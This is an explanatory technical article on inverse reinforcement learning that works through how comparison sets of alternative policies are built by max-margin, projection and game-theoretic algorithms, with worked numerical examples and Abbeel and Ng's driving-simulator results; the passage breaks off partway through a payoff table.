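# Approximating the policy set in inverse reinforcement learning when exhaustive enumeration is infeasible

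## What is the expert compared with, and why can the alternatives not all be listed?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function, a numerical measure of what the agent wants, from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists later applications, including helicopter aerobatics, taxi route prediction and pedestrian modelling.

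In classical methods, a reward explains an expert's behaviour only if nothing else the expert could have done would have earned more of it. Taken literally, this test compares the expert with every alternative, but even a toy problem has too many alternatives for a computer to check. Practical methods therefore compare the expert with a small set of alternatives, and much of the theory concerns when that is safe.

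### The model, with a driver as the case

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to explain why one might want to infer a reward. A driver balances following distance, speed, lane choice and the risk of a collision. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how much each factor should count.

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (for the car, its lane and the positions of the traffic around it) and a set of actions. Abbeel and Ng's simulator had five actions, three that steered the car to a lane and two that took it off the road on the left or the right. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and a start distribution gives the chance of each initial state. An MDP also has a reward function, which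 assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the average discounted sum of rewards from following it, with the first state drawn from the start distribution.

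In IRL the analyst has all of this except the reward. Instead, the analyst has demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert at work. For each driving style that Abbeel and Ng wanted to imitate, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples. Such recordings only allow an estimate of how the expert behaves, but the logic is easier to follow if we first assume that the expert's policy is fully known.

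### The defining condition and its trivial solution

Call the expert's policy π_E. A reward function R explains the expert when π_E is optimal for it:

value of π_E under R ≥ value of π under R, for every π in the full policy set.

The full policy set contains every policy available in the MDP, including bad ones such as swerving onto the verge whenever the road is clear. The violation is the amount by which the best policy in this set outperforms the expert under R. A violation of zero means the expert is optimal for R.

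A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition but explains nothing about the expert's behavior. Every policy then has value zero, so the expert does as well as all the others. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gave the first algorithms for the problem, treats this degeneracy as a key issue, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still opens its account of IRL with the same warning.

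Ruling out the zero reward does not leave a unique answer either. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward in every state, does not change the ranking of policies. Often, substantially different rewards also make the expert optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in an ordinary MDP does not identify the reward.

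*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes recent work in which researchers make the problem well posed by changing the goal to finding the feasible reward set. This set contains all reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell instead looked for the feasible reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the others. They measured this separation by the margin, the amount by which the expert's policy outperforms the best other policy in the comparison. A zero reward has a margin of zero, so it ranks below any reward that puts the expert strictly ahead.

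The search for a large margin needs a limit on the size of the reward, since doubling every reward also doubles the margin. Abbeel and Ng cap the length of the vector of reward weights at 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, bounds the reward in each state and adds a penalty on large rewards. These limits are conventions, and so is the rule of choosing the feasible reward with the largest margin. A driver's behaviour does not show that the driver strongly prefers good driving to the next-best alternative.

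### Linear rewards turn each alternative into an inequality

Most of the methods that work with a comparison set assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of k features, which are measurable facts about state s, and w is the list of their unknown weights. The driving simulator had 15 features. Five recorded which lane or shoulder the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in its lane. Abbeel and Ng note that assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it looks, because giving every state-action pair its own feature makes it possible to represent any reward, though this requires a great many weights.

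Substitute the linear reward into the definition of value. The value of π is the average, over episodes run under π, of

w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …

The weights do not depend on the time step or on chance, so they come out of the sum and out of the average. What remains is the average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …, a vector with one entry per feature. This vector is the policy's feature expectations, μ(π), and

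value of π = w·μ(π).

Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they differ in detail. When the demonstrator in Abbeel and Ng's experiment drove considerately, the feature expectations were about 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle lane, 0.13 for the left lane, 0.07 for the right-hand shoulder and zero for collisions. The lane and shoulder values sum to 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

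With μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, the defining condition becomes

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0, for every π in the full policy set.

Each alternative policy adds one linear inequality on the weights w, which restricts w to one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The feasible weights are those that satisfy all of these inequalities.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the region of reward weights that make a policy optimal in a grid of six cells with two features, white and grey. They found the region's boundaries by changing one action at a time, a shortcut with its own theory. The policy goes to the terminal cell in the top left corner and avoids the grey cell. It is optimal exactly when both colours have negative weight and grey is bad enough to justify the detour from the top right. A single demonstration from a less revealing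 starting cell left open the possibility that the two colours were equally bad. Incomplete demonstrations therefore add to the ambiguity that would remain even if the whole policy were visible.

### How many inequalities there are

If policies may choose actions at random, there are infinitely many of them. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, however, the analyst needs to compare the expert only with the deterministic policies, which fix one action in each state. At least one of these is always optimal, a result that *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) credits to Bellman. An expert who does at least as well as every deterministic policy therefore does at least as well as every policy.

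The number of remaining policies is finite but still too large to list. With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ deterministic policies, because each state can be assigned any of the k actions (Mansour and Singh, 2013, *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*). A 5×5 grid with four actions has 4²⁵ policies, or about 1.1×10¹⁵. A computer that checked a million policies a second would take about 36 years to check them all. The grid in Abbeel and Ng's experiments was 128 by 128, also with four actions, which gives 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ policies, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. The IISc lecture lists the exponential number of constraints as a disadvantage of the margin formulation and says that in practice nobody can build the constraint set from all policies.

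Finding the best policy for one given reward is much easier than listing all policies. Mansour and Singh point out that linear programming and value iteration, two standard ways of solving an MDP, find such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description when the discount factor is fixed. Methods with a comparison set therefore use reinforcement learning to find the alternatives that matter under the current guess at the reward, without ever listing them all.

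### Four policies

A small example shows why comparing the expert with a few alternatives can give the same result as comparing it with all of them. There is one state with four actions, and the episode ends after one action. Discounting therefore has no effect, each action corresponds to a deterministic policy, and a policy's feature expectations are the features of its outcome. The first feature could represent progress along the road and the second could represent distance from other cars. The expert chooses E, and the true weights, which the analyst does not know, are (0.5, 0.5).

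| Policy | Feature expectations | Value under the true weights | E does at least as well when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | w₂ ≥ (2/3)w₁ |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | w₂ ≤ (3/2)w₁ |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 |
| E (expert) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | always |

E does at least as well as A when 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ w₁, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ (2/3)w₁. Comparing E with B gives the same condition with the weights swapped, w₁ ≥ (2/3)w₂. Together these imply w₂ ≥ (4/9)w₂, so w₂ cannot be negative, and by the same argument neither can w₁. If either weight is zero, the two conditions force the other to be zero too. Excluding the zero reward, E is therefore optimal exactly when both weights are positive and w₂/w₁ lies between 2/3 and 3/2.

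If both weights are positive, their sum is too, so policy D's inequality holds automatically. Comparing E with only A and B therefore gives the same feasible set as the full comparison.

Brown and Niekum describe a way to measure such a reduction, which they credit to Cakmak and Lopes. It draws random weight vectors with entries between −1 and 1 and finds the fraction that satisfies the inequalities. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) likewise measures ambiguity by the volume of the feasible region. In the example here, A's inequality alone leaves half of the square of possible weights. Adding B's leaves one twelfth, and adding D's removes nothing more. A small set of alternatives can therefore suffice, but it matters which ones are chosen. Using only A and D would have left 7/24 of the square, including weights under which B is much better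 than E.

Plotting the four points shows which policies matter. A mixed policy draws one policy from a set at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of those policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each, so mixing fills in the region between the points. This region is a four-sided figure with corners D, A, E and B, in that order. The inequalities from A and B, the corners next to E, imply the one from D, the opposite corner. In any number of dimensions, if the expert's point is a corner, the inequalities from the corners joined to it by an edge imply all the others. A large problem may have a great many of these neighbouring corners, and nobody knows them in advance.

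The figure also shows what goes wrong when the expert is not optimal. For any nonzero weights, the feature expectations of an optimal policy must lie on the boundary of the attainable set. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) uses this fact in its proofs. Suppose the expert had achieved only (0.4, 0.4), which lies inside this set. The inequalities from A and B would then force both weights to be zero or negative, and the inequality from D would require their sum to be at least zero, so only the zero reward would remain. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng's paper, lists the assumption that the expert is optimal among the difficulties of the basic principle. Human experts are seldom exactly optimal, which is one reason why practical methods try to keep violations of the inequalities small instead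 of requiring that there be none.

### Recovering a reward or matching the expert

In the example, the largest margin under Abbeel and Ng's cap occurs at equal weights, about (0.71, 0.71), where E scores 0.14 higher than both A and B. These weights happen to match the true reward up to scale because the example is symmetric. An expert with true weights (0.55, 0.45) would also have chosen E, and the analyst would have wrongly reached the same estimate.

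Whether the mistake matters depends on what the analyst wants. It is harmless if the aim is a policy as good as the expert's in the same environment, because the wrong weights still pick out E. Brown and Niekum prove this more generally: any weights in the feasible set lead to a policy that loses nothing against the expert under the true reward, provided that the reward they produce is not constant across states. But weights of (0.6, 0.4), on the edge of the feasible range, make A and E equally good, and a learner that breaks the tie in favour of A earns 0.5 under the true weights, while the expert earns 0.6.

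Abbeel and Ng went further and made no claim to recover the reward. Their guarantee depends only on how closely a policy matches the expert's feature expectations. If the two are within a distance ε, the policy's value differs from the expert's by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less, including the true one. The driving experiment had no true reward to score against, so they reported how closely the learned feature expectations matched the demonstrator's. For the considerate style, the learned policy spent 0.60 of its time in the right lane and 0.23 in the middle lane, compared with 0.60 and 0.20 for the demonstrator.

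Recovering the reward is the harder aim, and it matters when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi give transfer as one of the main attractions of IRL, because a small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. Suppose the decision above gains a fifth action with features (1, 0.15). Under the true weights it is worth 0.575, so E remains the best choice. An analyst who had settled on weights of (0.58, 0.42), well inside the feasible range, would value the new action at 0.643 and E at 0.6, and would switch to the new action.

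Recovering a policy and recovering a reward call for different measures of success. Arora and Doshi advise against measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards, because rewards that differ in scale can produce identical behaviour, and rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states where two policies disagree is also unreliable when one wrong action can ruin the task. Arora and Doshi settle on measuring how much value is lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. This suits an analyst who wants a policy, but a low loss in the original environment is weak evidence that the learned reward is right, since every reward inside the feasible range of the four-policy example has zero loss.

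## How does reinforcement learning build the comparison set?

In the four-policy example, a plot of four points showed why comparing the expert with A and B was enough. We can't draw such a plot for a driving task. The usual way to find the alternatives that matter is to guess a reward, compute the policy that earns the most under it, and check whether that policy outscores the expert. If it does, the guess was wrong, so the policy joins the comparison set and the next guess has to take it into account.

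### Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded behaviour

This loop is as old as the first IRL algorithms. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains three of them, and two require the expert's whole policy. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which Ng and Russell call the more realistic case. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the third algorithm in detail, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains how it starts. In the notation used so far, the steps are these:

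1. Pick a policy at random. It is the first member, π₁, of the comparison set.
2. Estimate the expert's feature expectations μ_E from the recordings: add up the discounted features along each trajectory and average over trajectories.
3. Run the newest member of the comparison set m times from the start distribution and average its discounted features in the same way.
4. Find the weights w that maximise p(w·μ_E − w·μ(π₁)) + … + p(w·μ_E − w·μ(π_k)), with every weight between −1 and 1. The function p penalises cases where the expert trails.
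5. Use reinforcement learning to find the best response to w, add it to the comparison set, and return to step 3.

Step 3 is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random simulations. Each policy needs only one batch of simulations, because its value is w·μ(π) and the stored average can be reused to calculate that value under every later reward estimate.

The discounted sum has infinitely many terms, but a simulated episode has to stop after finitely many steps. Abbeel and Ng show that if features lie between 0 and 1, stopping after H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps gives an error of at most ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is about 690.

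In step 4, each term applies p to the expert's lead over one policy. If x is that lead,

p(x) = x when x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x when x < 0.

A deficit of 0.1 therefore lowers the objective by as much as a lead of 0.2 raises it. Fischer describes the factor 2 as a heuristic choice, and *[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* (2024) replaces it with an adjustable constant. The penalty discourages deficits rather than forbidding them, because with a limited list of features, the zero reward may be the only one under which the expert never trails.

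Because p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, step 4 is still a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Each policy has an extra variable z, which must be at most x and at most 2x, and the program maximises the sum of the z's. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

The four-policy example shows the effect of the doubling. Suppose the comparison set holds two policies with A's feature expectations and one with B's. Without the doubling, the best weights are (−1, 1). The expert then leads each copy of A by 1 and trails B by 1, for a total of 1. Weights of (1, 1) put the expert ahead of all three policies but give a total of 0.6. With the doubling, the total at (−1, 1) falls to zero, and the best weights become (2/3, 1), where the expert ties with B and beats both copies of A.

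Doubling is not always enough. With four copies of A and one of B, the program returns to the weights (−1, 1), because four leads outweigh one deficit even when the deficit counts double. The loop then corrects this, since B is the best response to those weights and enters the set a second time. But the answer still depends on how many near-copies of each policy are in the set, which has nothing to do with what the expert wants.

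The algorithm does well when it starts from a single copy of A. Its first weights are (−1, 1), under which B scores 1 and the expert scores 0, so B joins the set. The second weights are (1, 1), and the best response to them is E, the expert's own policy. The expert's lead over E is zero and adds nothing to the total, so the program returns (1, 1) every time from then on.

The algorithm has no formal test for convergence. The Gradient's version stops after a large number of iterations, and Fischer's stops when the reward looks satisfactory.

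### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop and replaced the total with the worst case. Given policies π₀, …, π_{i−1}, round i of their max-margin algorithm computes

t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over j of w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)).

For any particular w, the inner minimum is the expert's lead over its strongest rival in the comparison set. The outer maximum picks the w that makes this smallest lead as large as possible. An equivalent form is to maximise t subject to

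w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π_j) + t for every j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

The number t is the margin, and the loop stops if t is at or below a tolerance ε. Otherwise, reinforcement learning finds the best response to w, simulation gives that policy's feature expectations, and the next round begins with the policy added to the set. Extra copies of A have no effect here, because repeating a number does not change a minimum.

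The constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 confines the weight vector to a ball, whose curved surface a linear program cannot handle, so the max-margin step needs a quadratic program. A linear program can handle Ng and Russell's constraint because limiting each weight to between −1 and 1 gives a box with flat sides.

*Imitation Learning*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook, gives code for the same loop but also forbids negative weights. This constraint would change little in the four-policy example, where starting from A would give first weights of (0, 1) and B would still be the best response. It would matter more in the driving task, because a reward that penalises collisions needs either a negative weight on collisions or a feature that records their absence.

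The max-margin step is also the problem solved by a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. The expert's feature expectations have the label +1, and those of every policy in the comparison set have −1. The weights are the unit vector perpendicular to the separating boundary, and the margin is the width of the gap.

The margin is also the distance from μ_E to the nearest point of the convex hull, which is the set of feature expectations that mixtures of policies in the comparison set can achieve. If the margin is 0.1, no reward in the ball puts the expert more than 0.1 ahead of every policy found so far, and some mixture of those policies has feature expectations within 0.1 of the expert's.

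### Running the example from A

Take A as the first policy and leave out estimation error. The reinforcement learning step returns an exact optimum.

| Round | Comparison set | Weights | Margin | Best response | Value of best response | Value of expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.555, 0.832) | 0.721 | B | 0.832 | 0.166 |
| 2 | A, B | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.141 | E | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| 3 | A, B, E | not unique | 0 | – | – | – |

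In round 1 the only evidence is the difference between the expert and A, which is (0.6, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.6). Dividing this by its length, 0.721, gives the weights (−0.555, 0.832), which penalize progress along the road. This is a poor guess at the true weights of (0.5, 0.5), but a natural one when the analyst sees only that the expert gave up 0.4 of the first feature and gained 0.6 of the second. Under this guess, B, which has none of the first feature and as much as possible of the second, scores 0.832. The expert scores 0.166, so the violation is the difference, 0.666.

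In round 2 the expert leads A by −0.4w₁ + 0.6w₂ and B by 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂. Moving away from equal weights raises one lead and lowers the other, so the smaller lead is largest when the weights are equal. At (0.707, 0.707), the expert leads each by 0.141. A and B both score 0.707 and E scores 0.849, so the best response is the expert's own policy and the violation is zero.

Adding E to the comparison set introduces the constraint w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_E + t, which holds only if t is zero or less. The largest possible margin is then zero, and every weight vector in the ball for which the expert does at least as well as A and B attains it. These vectors include (0.707, 0.707), (0.6, 0.4), and (0, 0), the zero reward that the margin was meant to exclude. Maximizing the margin therefore no longer picks out a single reward.

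An analyst who wants a policy is unaffected, because E is in the set, but one who wants a reward should keep the weights from round 2. The analyst can stop once the best response no longer beats the expert, before the expert's own policy enters the set and reduces the margin to zero.

The starting policy also affects what the comparison set is good for. If the learner starts from D, the first weights are already (0.707, 0.707) and the best response is E, so the margin reaches zero with only D and E in the set. The learner again finds the right policy, after a single best response. But D's inequality rules out only half of all weight vectors. The remaining half includes (1, 0), under which A scores 1 and the expert scores 0.6. A set can therefore be sufficient for matching the expert but do very little to narrow down which rewards explain the expert.

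### The loop as constraint generation

With one inequality for every policy, the full max-margin problem is to maximise t subject to

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + t for every π in the full policy set, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Constraint generation is a general technique for problems like this, with few unknowns and far too many constraints to write down. It first solves the problem with a few constraints, then adds the omitted constraint that the solution violates most and solves again. The technique is useful when finding the most violated constraint is much easier than listing all the constraints.

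At any point in the loop, the constraint for policy π fails by

w·μ(π) + t − w·μ_E.

The weights, the margin and the expert's feature expectations are fixed at that point, so the most violated constraint is the one for the policy with the largest w·μ(π). That policy is by definition the best response, so solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem finds the most violated constraint even when there are too many candidates to enumerate. In round 1 of the example, B's constraint is violated by 0.832 + 0.721 − 0.166 = 1.387, E's by 0.721 and D's by 0.555, so B is added.

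Adding a constraint can only narrow the choice of weights, so the margin never rises from one round to the next. In the example, it falls from 0.721 to 0.141 to zero. Each of these values is an upper bound on the margin of the full problem. If the best response violates no constraint, then no policy in the full set does, so the solution found with a few constraints also solves the full problem. The analyst can establish this without enumerating the full set, provided that the solver has found the best response.

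The same reasoning explains why the margin had to reach zero. The full policy set contains the expert's own policy, whose constraint allows no positive margin. With exact calculations, a loop that runs to the end will therefore always reach a point where the margin no longer favors one feasible reward over another. But an estimate of μ_E from a few recorded trajectories may lie outside the region that policies can reach, and the margin can then stay above zero no matter how many policies the loop adds.

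None of this guarantees that the loop finishes soon, but Abbeel and Ng bound the number of rounds it needs. Their bound depends on the number of features, the discount factor and ε, but not on the number of policies.

### What comes out when the loop stops

If the analyst sets ε = 0.2, the loop stops in round 2, as soon as it computes the margin of 0.141. It never finds E and has only A and B.

The stopping rule guarantees that for every weight vector of length 1 or less, at least one policy in the set scores no more than ε below the expert. This policy depends on the weights. It is A if the driver cares only about progress, and B if the driver cares only about distance from other cars. The analyst does not know the true weights, so they cannot tell from the guarantee alone which policy to use.

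Abbeel and Ng offer two ways out. A person can examine the policies and pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, a second quadratic program finds the mixture closest to the expert:

minimise ‖μ_E − (λ₀μ(π₀) + … + λ_nμ(π_n))‖₂, with every λ_j ≥ 0 and the λ's summing to 1.

The learner then follows the mixed policy that draws π_j with probability λ_j. The best mixture of A and B draws each with probability 0.5 and has feature expectations (0.5, 0.5). These are 0.141 from the expert's, and the mixture earns 0.5 under the true weights, compared with the expert's 0.6. This loss of 0.1 is the largest possible at that distance for a weight vector of length 0.707.

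A mixture does not need all the policies found. By Carathéodory's theorem, a result in convex geometry, k + 1 of them suffice when there are k features, so 16 would be enough for the driving simulator's 15 features.

The match holds on average but not necessarily in any single episode. A mixed driver who follows A on half of all trips and B on the other half never makes a trip that looks like (0.5, 0.5). If that is unacceptable, a single policy that behaves the same way on every trip is preferable. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Bowling and Schapire, 2008) describes a method that returns such stationary policies and reports that it runs up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

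Unlike the exact inequalities, the loop can also handle an expert who is not optimal. Suppose again that the expert achieves only (0.4, 0.4), although a policy with (0.6, 0.6) is available. The loop starts from A and finds B, as before. The next weights are (−0.707, −0.707), because the expert has less of both features than an even mixture of A and B. The best response to these weights is D. A mixture of 40 per cent A, 40 per cent B and 20 per cent D reproduces (0.4, 0.4) exactly, so the margin is zero.

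The loop matched the expert, as intended, including the expert's mistakes. It never generated the policy worth 0.6 under the true weights because none of its reward estimates favoured that policy. A person who inspected the set and chose A or B would do somewhat better than the mixture, because each is worth 0.5 and the expert is worth only 0.4.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that avoids the quadratic program during the loop. It keeps a single point, μ̄, as a running approximation to the expert's feature expectations. At the start, μ̄ is the first policy's feature expectations. Each round then does the following:

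1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄ and t = ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂. Stop if t ≤ ε.
2. Find the best response to w and its feature expectations μ.
3. Replace μ̄ with the projection of μ_E onto the line through μ̄ and μ:

μ̄_new = μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄)] (μ − μ̄).

The fraction in brackets is how far to move from the old point towards the new policy. It lies between 0 and 1 if the solutions are exact and μ_E is attainable. The running point is therefore the feature expectations of some mixed policy, and the fractions give the mixing probabilities as the loop runs.

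In the example, μ̄ starts at A = (1, 0), so w = (−0.4, 0.6) and t = 0.721. The best response is B. The displacement from A to B is (−1, 1) and the fraction is 1/2, so the new point is (0.5, 0.5). Now w = (0.1, 0.1), which points to E, and t = 0.141. The next projection lands on E and leaves w = (0, 0). The projection algorithm therefore ends with the zero reward as its estimate, whereas the max-margin algorithm ended with a range of rewards to choose from.

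Up to that point, the two methods agree on every direction and margin in this example, but in larger problems their results can differ. The max-margin algorithm uses the nearest point in the whole region spanned by the policies so far. The projection algorithm searches only the line between its old point and the newest policy, so it may find a point that isn't as near, even with the same policies. It still converged slightly faster in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld tests, and each of its updates takes a few multiplications and no solver.

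*[RL] Inverse Reinforcement Learning (IRL)* uses the name "projection algorithm" for the final mixing step, which is a separate calculation.

### Five driving styles

The driving experiment shows the loop at work with human demonstrations. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Abbeel and Ng defined five styles:

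- "Nice" put avoiding collisions first, then preferred lanes further to the right, and left the road only as a last resort.
- "Nasty" hit as many cars as possible.
- "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane but swerved off the road to avoid cars in it.
- "Right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane.
- "Middle lane" stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, so it drove straight into them.

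The unsafe styles make the test more informative because an algorithm with a built-in preference for sensible driving could pass on the first style but would fail on the second.

For the reinforcement learning step, Abbeel and Ng solved a discretised version of the problem, replacing continuous quantities with a finite grid of values. They ran 30 iterations for every style, rather than stopping when the margin reached a tolerance, and then selected a policy by inspection. The table shows two of the five styles and some of the features. The weights come from the reward estimate that generated each selected policy.

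| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| | Weight | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nasty | Demonstrator | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.291 | 0.706 |
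| | Learned policy | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.733 |
| | Weight | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |

For the "right lane nasty" style, the learned policy stays within 0.03 of the demonstrator on every feature shown. The match is looser for the "nasty" style, where the learned policy collides slightly more often than the demonstrator but spends 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47 per cent. If hitting cars is the whole point of the style, the choice of lane hardly matters, and a person choosing a policy by eye can ignore the difference. Matching feature expectations still counts it as an error of 0.15.

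Abbeel and Ng report that, judged qualitatively, the algorithm reproduced the style in all five cases. There was no true reward to score against, so the only numerical check is the comparison of feature expectations, which rests on a single two-minute recording per style. The result also depends partly on human judgement, because a person who knew the intended style picked which of the loop's candidates to report.

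The weights mostly make intuitive sense, although the theory provides no guarantees about them. Both styles in the table have positive weights on collisions, whereas the nice style's weight was −0.077. But the weights poorly predict how the car divides its time. The right lane nasty demonstrator spent more than twice as long off the road on the right as in the right lane, yet the two features have almost the same weight. Time off the road partly depends on where the other cars were and when there was one to hit, which a single feature's weight does not capture.

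## How many policies must the set contain?

Abbeel and Ng ran the loop for 30 rounds on each driving style, so they compared the expert with about 30 policies. A mixture that matches the expert needs at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features, but the loop may have to generate many more to find the right ones. The proven upper bounds on the number of rounds are in the millions even for a gridworld.

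### A match needs at most k + 1 policies

The proof of Carathéodory's theorem is also a recipe for thinning out a mixture. Suppose a mixture of N policies has the feature expectations we want, and N is larger than k + 1. Look for numbers c₁, …, c_N, not all zero, with

c₁ + … + c_N = 0 and c₁μ(π₁) + … + c_Nμ(π_N) = 0.

This is a system of k + 1 linear equations in more than k + 1 unknowns, so it has a nonzero solution. Subtracting any multiple of the c's from the mixing probabilities changes neither their sum nor the mixture's feature expectations. We can increase the multiple until one of the probabilities reaches zero, drop that policy, and repeat until k + 1 policies are left.

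In the four-policy example, an equal mixture of A, B, D and E has feature expectations (0.4, 0.4). The c's are −3 for A and B, 1 for D and 5 for E. Subtracting 0.05 times the c's from the equal probabilities removes E and leaves 0.4 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.2 on D, which is the mixture the loop found for the suboptimal expert. Adding 1/12 times the c's to the equal probabilities instead removes both A and B and leaves 1/3 on D and 2/3 on E. So k + 1 is an upper bound, and some matches need fewer policies. If the expert is optimal for a nonzero reward, k policies are enough, because the expert's point lies on a flat face of the attainable region, and that face has at most k − 1 dimensions.

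When there are very many features, an approximate match can need far fewer than k + 1 policies. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* proves that a player in a two-player game can get within ε of the best result by choosing at random from a list of about ln(c)/(2ε²) options, where c is the number of options open to the opponent and ε is a fraction of the payoff range. If the opponent picks a feature and a sign, c is 2k. For a million features and an error of 5 per cent, about 2,900 policies suffice. For 64 features and an error of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 24,000, so Carathéodory's bound of 65 is far better.

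These counts also limit how quickly a loop can finish, because a method that adds one policy per round needs at least as many rounds as the match requires policies. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* uses this reasoning to turn lower bounds on mixture size into lower bounds on iterations. For example, suppose an expert faces a single decision and chooses uniformly at random among 64 actions, each of which switches on its own feature. No mixture of n deterministic policies can get closer to this expert than √(1/n − 1/64). With 30 policies the distance is at least 0.13, and it reaches zero only when the set contains all 64 policies.

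### Each round brings the mixture closer

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 gives a ceiling on the number of rounds. Both the max-margin and the projection algorithm reach a margin of at most ε within

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The number of states does not appear in the bound, and neither does the number of policies.

The proof comes down to a right triangle. Let μ̄ be the feature expectations of the current mixture and d its distance from μ_E. The weights point from μ̄ towards μ_E, and reinforcement learning returns the best response μ. Since the expert's own policy was available, μ scores at least as high as μ_E under these weights. In the least helpful case it scores exactly the same and lies off to one side, at a distance D from μ_E. The three points then form a triangle with its right angle at μ_E. Every point on the side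 from μ̄ to μ is a mixture that the learner can follow, and the nearest of them to the expert is at a distance of

d · D/√(D² + d²).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance by D/√(D² + d²) or less. With features between 0 and 1, each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so D is at most √k/(1 − γ). As long as d is at least ε, the distance after i rounds is no more than

( √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²) )ⁱ · √k/(1 − γ),

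and solving for i gives the theorem. The lemma in the published proof has k where this formula has √k, which would make the ceiling about k times higher. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, derive the step again with √k. Their quantum algorithm makes each round cheaper when there are many features or actions, but its ceiling on the number of rounds is the same as for their classical version.

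The projection algorithm moves to the point constructed in the proof, and the max-margin algorithm gets at least as close to the expert. In the four-policy example, A and B are both 0.721 from the expert, so a loop that starts from A and adds B should end up within 0.51 of the expert. It ends up 0.141 away because B scores far higher than the expert under the first weights, rather than just matching it.

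### A game between weights and policies

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a two-player game and brought the dependence on the number of features down from k ln k to ln k. One player picks weights w that are zero or positive and sum to 1. The other picks a mixed policy ψ and wins w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E, the learner's lead over the expert, which the weight player loses. The value of the game is

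v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

The payoff matrix has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. Each entry is the policy's lead over the expert on that feature:

| | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
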